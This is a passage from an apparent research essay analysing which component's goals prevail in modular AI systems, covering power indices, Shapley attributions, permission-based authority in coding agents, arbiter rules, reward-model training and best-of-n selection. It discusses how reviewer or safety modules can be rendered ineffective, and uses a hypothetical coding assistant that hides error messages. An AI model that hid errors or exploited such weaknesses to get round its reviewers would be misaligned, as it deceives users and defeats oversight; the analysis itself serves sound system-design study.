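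For exact speculative decoding, the swap test gives the same result as the proof. Let A be the large model and B the draft model. The proportion of safe choices depends only on A, whichever choices B makes more likely, so B's share is zero in every row.

### Votes and power

If an arbiter works by voting, we can learn something about each component's influence from the voting rule, without running the system. Political scientists do this with power indices, which measure how often a member's vote can change the result. That frequency can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes.

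The Council of the European Economic Community in 1958 is a well-known example of a body in which one member's vote could never change the outcome. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11.

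In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index that applies the Shapley value to voting. The value v(S) is 1 if the members of S have enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. If the six countries join a coalition one at a time, there are 720 possible orders, and a country's index is the fraction of them in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, ignores order. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

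| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

The two indices give slightly different values because they weight coalitions differently, but both give Belgium and the Netherlands a larger share of power than of votes. Luxembourg's zero depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 13, Luxembourg could have turned a losing 12 votes into a winning 13.

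An engineer who gives a safety module one vote out of 17 might wrongly assume that it has about 6% of the power, as someone might have assumed about Luxembourg. The engineer can catch such errors with the indices, which require only the weights and the threshold.

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices do not measure goal influence, because they ignore what the members want. Shapley–Shubik treats every order as equally likely, and Banzhaf treats every coalition as equally likely. Suppose an arbiter used the Council's weights, and the three modules with four votes were copies of one model with the same prompt and the same information. They would nearly always vote together, and their 12 votes would be enough to decide the matter. The two modules with two votes each would then have almost no influence, despite each having an index of about 15%. If the large modules usually disagreed, the small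 ones might instead settle most decisions. An index of zero is more informative, since a module whose vote can never change the result has no influence through its vote, however the others vote. It could still influence decisions in other ways, such as by supplying information that other modules use.

### Contributions to performance

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also applies Shapley values to the modules of an AI agent, but to find out which modules make the agent succeed. It divides the agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning about the situation, turning decisions into actions, and reflecting on failures. At first, a small model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four. The researchers then replaced it with a stronger model in every combination of modules, 16 in all, and measured the agent's success rate on each task.

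With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, the success rate on mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The action module accounted for 44 percentage points of the increase, reasoning for 13, and planning and reflection for about 4 each. On command-line tasks, reasoning accounted for 46 points and action for 7. The most important module therefore depended on the task, even with the same pair of models.

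When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model, the sizes of the Shapley values changed. The ranking of the tested models was more stable, with about 92% of pairwise comparisons keeping the same order for the reasoning module but only 58% for reflection.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched components on and off instead of upgrading them. The five components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which make 32 combinations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Liu scored answers by how closely their words matched the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Shapley values were:

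| Component | Shapley value on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

Tool use accounts for 70% of the total when signs are ignored. Across ten repeated runs, an agent with only tool use scored 0.233 on average, and an agent with all five components scored 0.177. On school mathematics problems, the best agent had three components and answered 43% correctly, compared with 24% for the agent with all five and 22% for tool use alone. The harm from extra components largely disappeared with a more capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for which every combination Liu tested on HotpotQA scored almost the same. The particular values are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current agents, though the method applies to them too.

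Neither study measures goal influence. In both, v(S) measures success at a task that somebody else set, and the goal is the same in every combination of components. The studies varied what the components could do, whereas a swap test varies what they aim for. A search tool can account for most of an agent's success without making the agent prefer one outcome to another. Planning's negative value means that adding it made this small model worse at the task, not that the planner worked toward wrong answers.

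A component can also have goal influence without affecting performance. Suppose a selector picks between two correct answers to every question, one formal and one friendly. Replacing a selector that prefers formal answers with one that prefers friendly answers would change the system's manner but not its accuracy, so the selector's Shapley value for accuracy would be zero.

An experimenter could still use this design to measure goal influence by running the same 16 or 32 combinations, but giving each component a different objective instead of a stronger model and recording the system's trade-offs instead of its success rate. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, reaching 1,024 for ten components, so an experimenter would have to test a sample of them for larger systems.

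### Permission and authority

Developers often describe control in terms of permissions, such as which agent may edit files and which actions need a person's approval. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how much control these settings give each participant, or "principal", in practice. In a coding agent, the principals might be the user, the assistant that carries out commands, and a second language model that reviews those commands. For each outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, the paper looks for the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but could not if any member dropped out.

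For example, if a case handler at a bank can pay compensation to a client directly, the case handler is the only minimal sufficient coalition. If a payment reviewer must approve the payment, the coalition is the case handler and the reviewer. The bank can make the same payments in both cases, but in the second each payment requires two principals.

A principal's authority is an average over all the outcomes studied:

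a(p) = (1/|X|) · Σ 1/d(p, x).

Here X is the set of outcomes, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition for outcome x that includes principal p. A principal gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot help to bring the outcome about.

Chen, Jing and colleagues listed 599 outcomes and applied the measure to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. When Codex asks the user for approval, its assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. The assistant's authority is therefore (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764, and the user's is 0.233. In Full Access mode, the assistant's score rises to 1, mainly because it can bring about those 279 outcomes without the user. The total number of possible outcomes rises only from 597 to 599.

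Adding an agent can replicate authority or separate it. It replicates authority if the new agent can bring about the same outcomes independently. In Codex, an assistant can start further assistants with the same permissions, and each has the same score as the original, whose score doesn't fall. Adding an agent separates authority if the new agent's participation becomes necessary. When users of Gemini CLI turn on review by a second language model in the mode that otherwise requires almost no human approval, the assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer gets 0.450. A diagram of either system would show an extra agent, even though only separation increases the number of agents that must take part before something happens.

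The formula resembles a power index but does not divide a fixed total. Suppose A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can bring it about together. The Shapley value gives A two thirds and the others one sixth each, while AuthorityLens gives A 1 and the others 1/2 each. Chen, Jing and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a second route to an outcome doesn't reduce what the first holder can do. That is sensible for a security audit, which checks whether an agent could delete the files at all, but whose aims prevail depends heavily on how often each route is used.

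Authority in this sense is a capacity, so a reviewer that approves every request scores the same as one that examines each request and rejects half. If the first reviewer would approve everything whatever its objective, a swap test would show that it has no goal influence. Chen, Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores a reviewer's diligence and note that people accept most permission prompts. The measure also weights all 599 outcomes equally, so a minor change to a file counts as much as a serious loss of data.

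Components with equal scores can also differ in how they influence the outcome. When an assistant and a reviewer must act together, each gets 1/2 for the outcome, but the assistant proposes the action and the reviewer can only approve or block it. If the assistant never proposes the safest repair to a program, the reviewer cannot approve it. The reviewer can block bad proposals, but its ability to move the system toward good actions depends on what the assistant offers.

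A component with low authority can still have influence. Gemini CLI has a help agent that scores 0 for authority, because it cannot bring about any of the 599 outcomes or supply a necessary part of one. But if the assistant asked it which of two commands to use and usually followed the advice, changing the help agent's objective would change what the system did. A swap test would detect this influence, which an audit of permissions would miss.

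## How the rule for combining modules decides which one prevails

In a system of specialist modules, engineers can give the arbiter many rules for combining the modules' evaluations. Changing the rule can change which module prevails, even if the modules and their objectives stay the same.

Suppose three modules, M1, M2 and M3, score three possible actions:

| Module | Action a | Action b | Action c |
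|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| M2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| M3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 8 |

An arbiter that adds the scores picks b. If each module votes for its highest-scoring action and the most votes win, the arbiter picks c by two votes to one. An arbiter that chooses the action with the highest score from any module picks a, because M1 gives it 10. M1's objective has no effect under voting as long as M2 and M3 vote for the same action, and M2 and M3 have no effect under the highest-score rule as long as their scores stay below 10. No module scores b highest, so an arbiter that always picks some module's highest-scoring action can never pick b.

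### Influence through the scale of the scores

If an engineer multiplies all of M2's scores by 6, they become 0, 18 and 24. M2 still ranks the actions in the same order and with the same relative gaps, so its objective has not changed. But the sums are now 10, 27 and 28, so the adding arbiter switches from b to c. For this arbiter, the multiplication has the same effect as installing five more copies of M2. The highest-score rule also switches to c, but the result of the vote does not change.

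Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of reward scale on a simulated rabbit with one module rewarded for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The arbiter added the two modules' values. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the rabbit's score settled at a lower level. The score gave 1 point for eating, 0.5 for surviving a step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf.

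The same problem occurs when developers add up several rewards to train a language model. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those with above-average total reward more likely. The paper proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the more variable reward.

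Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When the two rewards were simply added, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. To fix this, they normalized the rewards, dividing each by its standard deviation before adding. A language model acting as judge then preferred the trained Llama model's translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% after training on the plain sum. Another model, Sarashina, was less affected. Its translations were preferred to the original's 66% of the time after training on the plain sum and 77% after training on the normalized rewards.

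Normalizing the scores of M1, M2 and M3 this way makes the adding arbiter pick b, whether or not someone multiplies M2's scores by 6. However, normalization lets an option that nobody would choose affect the result. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found this with modules that represent moral theories. Their arbiter weights each theory by its credence, the probability the designers assign to its being right.

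Suppose a trolley is about to hit ten people, and the agent can divert it toward one. A utilitarian module counts everyone harmed, so it scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −10. A deontological module counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores them at −1 and 0. Dividing each module's scores by their standard deviation makes the gap between the two options the same size for both modules. If the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism, it then diverts the trolley.

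Adding a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10 reverses the choice. Both modules rank it last, but it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more. After normalization, the gap between diverting the trolley and doing nothing is only 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology, so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman, whose method averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets, observed the same reversal in many cases. A component that supplies the options could therefore weaken a module by including an option that it scores very badly.

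No arbiter avoids every problem of this sort. Simpkins and Isbell cite a result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions no rule can do all of the following:

- work for any set of modules
- pick an action if every module prefers it
- keep the choice between two actions independent of whether a third is available
- ignore the scale of each module's scores
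- avoid giving the same module its way every time.

Simpkins and Isbell drop the last condition by treating the arbiter as a special module with its own reward. The arbiter learns which module to follow in each situation. With this design, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 no longer reduced the rabbit's score, but the test favored the arbiter because the arbiter's reward was the same as the score. The design also shifts influence over the system's goals to the arbiter, since its reward now determines when the system follows each module.

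### Q-decomposition and the illusion of control

If a system acts repeatedly, the value of an action depends partly on what the system does next, and therefore on the other modules. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed a system in which each module has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is module i's estimate of the total reward it will receive if the system takes action a in situation s and then carries on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step:

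1. Every module sends the arbiter a Q-value for each available action.
2. The arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Each module receives its own reward, rᵢ, and observes the new situation, s′.
4. Each module moves its estimate Qᵢ(s, a) toward rᵢ plus the discounted value of s′.

The difficulty is how to value s′ in step 4. Q-learning, a standard method, uses the module's own best next action, so the estimate moves toward

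rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

This would be correct if module i controlled the system alone. But the arbiter chooses the next action, and it may choose one that is bad for module i. Russell and Zimdars called this error the illusion of control.

The error can be large. Suppose the system is about to choose between a, b and c. M1 values that situation at 10, and M2 and M3 value it at 4 each, for a total of 18. But no single action gives all three modules their best result, and the highest total the system can get is 12, from b. The sum of the modules' best values is never less than the highest total from a single action, and it is greater whenever no action is best for all of them.

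Now add a fourth action, waiting, which brings no reward and leads to the same choice one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules' values for waiting add up to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is more than the 12 for b. The arbiter therefore waits every time, and all three modules get nothing, although b would have given them 6, 3 and 3.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "attractor" for a situation in which a system stays put instead of pursuing any advisor's goal. In its simplest example, the system can pursue one advisor's goal for a reward of r₁, pursue another advisor's goal for a reward of r₂, or stay put. Reaching either goal ends the task. If each advisor's values assume that the system will pursue that advisor's goal next, staying put has a total value of γr₁ + γr₂, where γ is the discount factor. The system stays put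 forever if this total is greater than both r₁ and r₂. This happens with any discount factor above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and above 0.75 if one reward is three times the other. Since the system can get stuck even when the rewards are unequal, the cause is not a tie, and adding randomness would not free it.

Laroche and colleagues also found attractors in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with one advisor for each possible fruit location. With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. The advisors' false estimates of what would happen next caused this behaviour, though an observer might infer that the system's goal was to stay in the middle.

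The illusion of control can also make a system start a plan that it will not finish. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man onto the track, and it has to lie to a guard to reach him. A utilitarian module under the illusion would value the lie as if the push were certain to follow. If the deontological module then outweighed the utilitarian module on the push, the agent would have lied without saving anyone.

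Russell and Zimdars's solution is for each module to learn from the action that the arbiter actually takes next, using a method called Sarsa. If that action is a*, module i moves its estimate toward

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a*).

Adding these targets across the modules gives the total reward plus γ times the total Q-value of a*. Because the arbiter always picks the action with the highest total Q-value, a single agent maximizing the sum of the modules' rewards would use the same equation. Russell and Zimdars found that the system then reaches the best policy for that sum, so its revealed goals are a weighted sum of its modules' goals, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

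Laroche and colleagues proved a matching result for advisors that each observe the whole situation. If they observe only part of it, they have to estimate what the arbiter will do, and the guarantee no longer holds. In Pac-Boy, each fruit's advisor observed only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit was still there, but the system still learned to play almost perfectly. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also removed the attractors, but when the researchers added noise to the rewards, the advisors could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

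### Priority orderings and W-learning

A designer may want one module, such as a safety check, to come first whatever the others' scores. A large weight cannot guarantee this, because a less important module with large enough scores could still outweigh it. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use a priority ordering instead. The top module excludes every action that scores more than a set tolerance, ε, below its best one:

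exclude a if maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) > ε.

The next module does the same with the remaining actions, and so on, until the last module chooses among whatever is left. In simulated robot tasks, this method preserved the priorities, while the comparison methods traded the tasks off against each other.

The tolerance can matter as much as the ordering. If M2 comes first with a tolerance of 1, it excludes a but allows b and c, and M1 then picks b. With a tolerance of 0.5, only c remains, so M1 has no influence. Multiplying M1's scores can't overturn M2's exclusions, but the scale of the top module's scores affects how much influence the others have. For example, multiplying M2's scores by 6 puts b 6 points below c, so a tolerance of 1 no longer allows b.

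Another approach is to let the module with the most to lose decide. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed this for robots with several goals. Each module i suggests its favourite action, aᵢ, with a strength Wᵢ, and the robot carries out the suggestion with the greatest strength. Every losing module then moves its strength toward

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)],

which is the value it expected from its own action minus what it got from the winner's. The winner's strength stays the same, so another module can take over only if its losses grow larger. These modules use ordinary Q-learning, so their estimates still contain the illusion of control.

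A later paper, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996), gives an example in which W-learning and the highest-score rule pick different actions. One module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. The highest-score rule picks the first action because 1.1 is the highest value. Under W-learning, the second module wins and the second action is taken, because the second module would lose 0.9 if it didn't get its preferred action, while the first would lose only 0.1. The second action's combined value to the two modules is 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the first.

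W-learning doesn't always produce the largest total. Among M1, M2 and M3, it picks option a, because M1 would lose 10 if the system chose c, while M2 and M3 would lose only 4 each if it chose a. It compares individual losses without adding them up, so M1 would still win against a hundred copies of M2. The adding arbiter would switch from b to c if seven copies of M2 replaced M2 and M3, and under voting two copies would be enough for c to win. Copying a module can therefore increase its influence under some rules and have no effect under others.

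Humphrys compared several rules on a simulated house robot that had to put out fires, watch strangers, clean up dirt and recharge:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner without modules | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with strengths based on part of the situation | 13.4 |
| W-learning, with strengths based on the whole situation | 14.9 |
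| Highest single score | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

In negotiated W-learning, each module calculates its loss from its own Q-values for the other modules' actions, instead of learning the loss from experience. Humphrys did not test an adding arbiter, but expected it might switch back and forth between goals without finishing any.

These results come from one simulated house. Humphrys used an automated search to find reward sizes that gave a high overall score for each method that combined modules without a central learner. The best reward found for the fire module was 1.00 under the highest-score rule but 0.34 under negotiated W-learning, so an engineer can't judge a module's influence from the size of its rewards without knowing the rule for combining modules.

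### Weighted sums and coalitions

Rules also differ in how much the system's behavior changes when the modules' weights change slightly. Suppose a delivery vehicle has a safety module whose best speed is 20 km/h and a punctuality module whose best speed is 60 km/h. Each module's score falls with the square of the distance from its best speed. An arbiter that maximizes the weighted sum of the scores picks the weighted average of the two speeds. If the safety module's weight rises from 49% to 51%, the vehicle slows from 40.4 to 39.6 km/h. If the module with the majority of the weight sets the speed instead, the same change slows the vehicle from 60 to 20 km/h.

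The speed chosen by a weighted sum can also change abruptly. If each module's score fell by a fixed amount for every km/h away from its preferred speed, the choice would jump from 60 to 20 km/h. A weighted sum produces compromises only if the system has intermediate options and the modules score them well enough.

In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the rule for combining moral theories determined whether the agent compromised. The agent could push a large man in front of a trolley, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing scored best under utilitarianism, doing nothing scored best under deontology, and diverting the trolley was a compromise. When the theories could cast votes strategically from equal budgets, the one with slightly more credence got its first choice, and the agent essentially never chose the compromise. When the rule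 summed normalized scores instead, the agent chose the compromise if the theories had similar credences.

Coalitions in organizations can produce similar reversals. In Levinthal and Pham's simulation, a firm with three divisions makes two yes-or-no strategic choices, one about a shared policy, such as whether to invest in a technology, and the other about how to measure performance. Each division also has seven policies of its own, which it gradually adapts to the firm's strategy. In each period, the firm reviews one of the two strategic choices. Every division supports the option that gives it better results, and the option whose supporters contribute more to profit wins. Levinthal and Pham compare this coalition with a well-meaning leader who picks whichever option gives the highest total performance, much as an adding arbiter would.

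After the firm settled on a strategy, one division's market, which started the same size as the others, grew to 21 times that size over 200 periods. When the divisions' goals conflicted mildly or moderately, the coalition changed the strategy once the divisions opposed to the old one served about 60 to 65% of the total market. The leader did not change it until their share was above 75%, which took roughly 35 to 48 periods longer. The leader counted the losses of divisions that had adapted to the old strategy, whereas a new coalition could ignore them.

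Both firms had only two options for each strategic choice, so any change they made was abrupt. The simulation therefore shows that a coalition can reverse direction after a smaller shift than a sum needs, but it doesn't show that sums change gradually. The result also depends on the divisions' ability to adapt. When Levinthal and Pham removed that ability, the leader did better at every level of conflict.

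A ruling coalition's strategy strengthens the coalition's own members. When goals conflicted strongly, the firm's initial performance measure, chosen at random, remained in place about 85% of the time. An arbiter with fixed weights has no such feedback. But if an arbiter gave more weight to modules that had recently scored high, a module that prevailed early could keep its influence in a similar way.

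## Reward models and other components that make the final selection

Arbiters in modular systems usually choose from a fixed list of actions. In a chatbot or a coding assistant, the final selector can choose only from options that another component writes. Premise 3 of the argument from organization theory implies that this selector moves the system's goals toward its own objective. The size of the shift depends on the options and on how much weight the selector's scores have, and one can calculate it for some common designs.

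### Training a generator against a reward model

Chatbot developers usually start from a base model, a language model trained to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make its outputs score higher with a reward model. If they maximized the score alone, the optimal model would always produce the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In practice, it makes a model's text less fluent and more repetitive.

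The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the base model. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to output x, π(x) for the trained model's probability, and r(x) for the reward. Developers then train the model to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base model, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals 0 only if they are identical. The positive number β sets how strongly departures from the base model are penalized.

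One can find the best policy without calculus. Combining the two sums gives

J(π) = β Σ π(x) log[π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / π(x)].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and define π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes these numbers add up to 1, so π* is a probability distribution. Substituting it into the formula gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π*(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same steps for agents that take many actions in a row. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

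Another way to write the result is

π*(x) ∝ exp([r(x) + β log π₀(x)]/β).

The trained model therefore produces one output more often than another exactly when r + β log π₀ is higher for the first. The system acts as if it valued this quantity, which is a weighted sum of two components' objectives, like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. It doesn't always choose the top-ranked output, because J also rewards variety. This interpretation follows Lee and colleagues in treating log π₀ as the base model's objective, although a high probability need not reflect a goal.

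Suppose a coding assistant can respond to a failing program by hiding the error message, patching the symptom or fixing the cause. The base model does these 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. The trained assistant then behaves as follows:

| β | Hides the error | Patches the symptom | Fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% |
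| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

As β falls, fixing the cause becomes more common than hiding the error at about 0.67, where 0.01 × exp(3/β) equals 0.90. The assistant's most common response is the one most probable under the base model when β is above that value, and the one the reward model scores highest when β is below it.

A swap test on the formula shows the same reversal. In this test, the alternative base model fixes the cause 90% of the time and hides the error 1% of the time, and the alternative reward model scores hiding at 3 and fixing at 0. The outcome is how often the assistant fixes the cause. The Shapley shares are 0.75 for the base model and 0.23 for the reward model when β is 1, but 0.22 and 0.78 when β is 0.5. Halving the penalty gives the reward model the larger share, although neither component has changed. Doubling every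 reward would have the same effect, because only the ratio of r to β matters.

Even a small β leaves the base model some control. If the base model gives an output a probability of zero, no finite reward can make that output appear. With β at 1, an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model needs a reward 13.7 points higher to become as common as one with a 90% chance.

These mathematical results describe the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues add that the theory doesn't yet explain some regularities in training runs. For example, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

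### Picking the best of several samples

Developers can also leave the generator as it is and select among its outputs at run time. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score, as WebGPT did with 64 answers.

If the generator produces an option with probability p, the chance that the option appears at least once among n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An option with a probability of 1% needs 69 samples for an even chance of appearing. With WebGPT's 64 samples, the option would be missing more often than not, and even a selector that strongly favoured it could not then choose it.

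Best-of-n selection changes the coding assistant's behaviour as follows:

| Samples | Hides the error | Patches the symptom | Fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 16 | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| 69 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 127 | 0% | 28% | 72% |

With 16 samples, the assistant fixes the cause about as often as it did after training with β at 1, but now it usually patches the symptom. Under the training formula, patching is not the most common response at any value of β. This is because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Raising the top score from 3 to 300 would change nothing here, but in training it would outweigh the base model's probabilities. Best-of-n therefore avoids the problem of scale, but an engineer can't use the scores to mark one option as far better than another.

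The KL divergence also measures how far best-of-n moves the system from its generator. Suppose that there are very many possible outputs, each with a tiny probability, and that no two have the same score. Rank them by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that the generator's outputs spread evenly along it. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

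∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence can be smaller when there are fewer distinct outputs, so this figure is in general an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states it as one. For the coding assistant with 16 samples, the bound is 1.84 and the actual divergence is 1.44. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate based on the generator's probabilities for the winning outputs.

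The bound holds for any scorer, including a badly flawed one. It grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.84 at 16 samples to 3.17 at 64. Best-of-n can also multiply the probability of any single output by at most n, because the selector can only choose from what the generator produces. If a generator writes a particular piece of insecure code once in a million attempts, a system that selects from 16 samples will return it at most 16 times in a million.

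A selector can make the final decision on every output while the generator still sets most of the system's goals. Korbak and colleagues describe a filter that discards any text containing a curse word and has the model write another. The remaining texts keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so the generator still determines everything except whether the text contains curse words. In exact speculative decoding, by contrast, the large model's checks eliminate any effect of the draft model's preferences on the output.

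### A selector that cannot write its own answer

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, built a question-answering system whose orchestrator decides which answer is final but never writes one. The same language model plays the orchestrator and all the workers, and the orchestrator has only three actions:

- **Discover** sends a new worker to solve the problem by an approach that the orchestrator describes.
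- **Compare** gives a worker several existing answers, from which it works out a single answer that may differ from all of them.
- **Accept** proposes an existing answer as final. Another worker, the verifier, then tries to refute it. If the verifier can't, the system returns the answer. If it can, its own answer joins the candidates and the work continues.

The verifier can send answers back to the orchestrator up to four times. If the orchestrator proposes a fifth answer, the system accepts it without a check.

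Meng and Zhang tested the system on 50 expert-written questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. When the candidates included a correct answer, the system returned a correct one 80.6% to 81.9% of the time, depending on the model. Combining these rates with the overall accuracy shows roughly where the system failed:

| Model | Correct final answer | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not returned |
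|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 8% | 17% |

For GPT-OSS, even a perfect selector would have failed on more than a third of the questions. For DeepSeek, choosing the wrong candidate caused about twice as many failures as having no correct candidate to choose.

The orchestrator also influences which answers the workers produce by describing approaches to them. When Meng and Zhang removed these descriptions, so that each new worker received only the problem, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with GPT-OSS, fell by 3.3 with DeepSeek and stayed the same with Gemma. The workers that compared answers wrote between 49% and 77% of the final answers. These figures don't measure influence on goals, but they show how much a selector depends on its candidates.

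In the same study, ordinary best-of-n selection with a language model as the judge did worse than a single answer in two of six cases, both with Gemma. On Humanity's Last Exam, best-of-n accuracy was 37.3%, against 42.7% for a single answer. Meng and Zhang attribute most of Gemma's poor selection there to the format of the judge's replies. The judge tended to reply in prose, and the software treated the first number in the reply as the judge's choice. A parsing rule with no objective of its own therefore made many of the final selections.

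### When the proposer gets its way

A component that can only accept or reject a single proposal has even less choice. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this situation for public budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending defaults to a level already fixed by law.

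In a simple version with one chooser, suppose the fallback is 0, the chooser's ideal is 5 and the proposer's ideal is 9, and each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. The proposer offers 9, and the chooser accepts because 9 is 4 away from its ideal and 0 is 5 away. The chooser makes the final decision, but the outcome is the proposer's ideal. If the chooser could have named any number, the outcome would have been 5.

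The fallback determines how far the proposer can go. If the fallback is a number q below 5, the chooser will accept anything up to 10 − q, so the proposer can get 8 when the fallback is 2 but only 6 when it is 4. If the fallback is 5, the chooser rejects every change. Romer and Rosenthal proved a similar result for majority votes, assuming that the proposer wants as much spending as possible and knows the voters' preferences. When the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further can raise the budget that passes but never reduces it. They also found that most voters may be better off if the proposer can impose some tax without a vote, because rejecting the proposal would then still leave them with some service.

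In a composite AI system, the proposer might be an agent that offers one plan, and the chooser might be a reviewer that can approve the plan or leave the task undone. If the reviewer's objective ranks an unfinished task very low, the reviewer will approve almost any plan. By analogy with the budget model, engineers could strengthen the reviewer without giving it new power over the agent, either by supplying a better fallback, such as a simple plan known to be safe, or by having several generators with different objectives make proposals.

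A setter that makes several proposals in a row can do better still against a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter that fits each proposal to what the legislature has approved so far. The setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals. This result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many settings with a rich set of policies. It also requires several voters who disagree, because a single chooser that looks ahead would never accept a sequence ending in something worse than the fallback.

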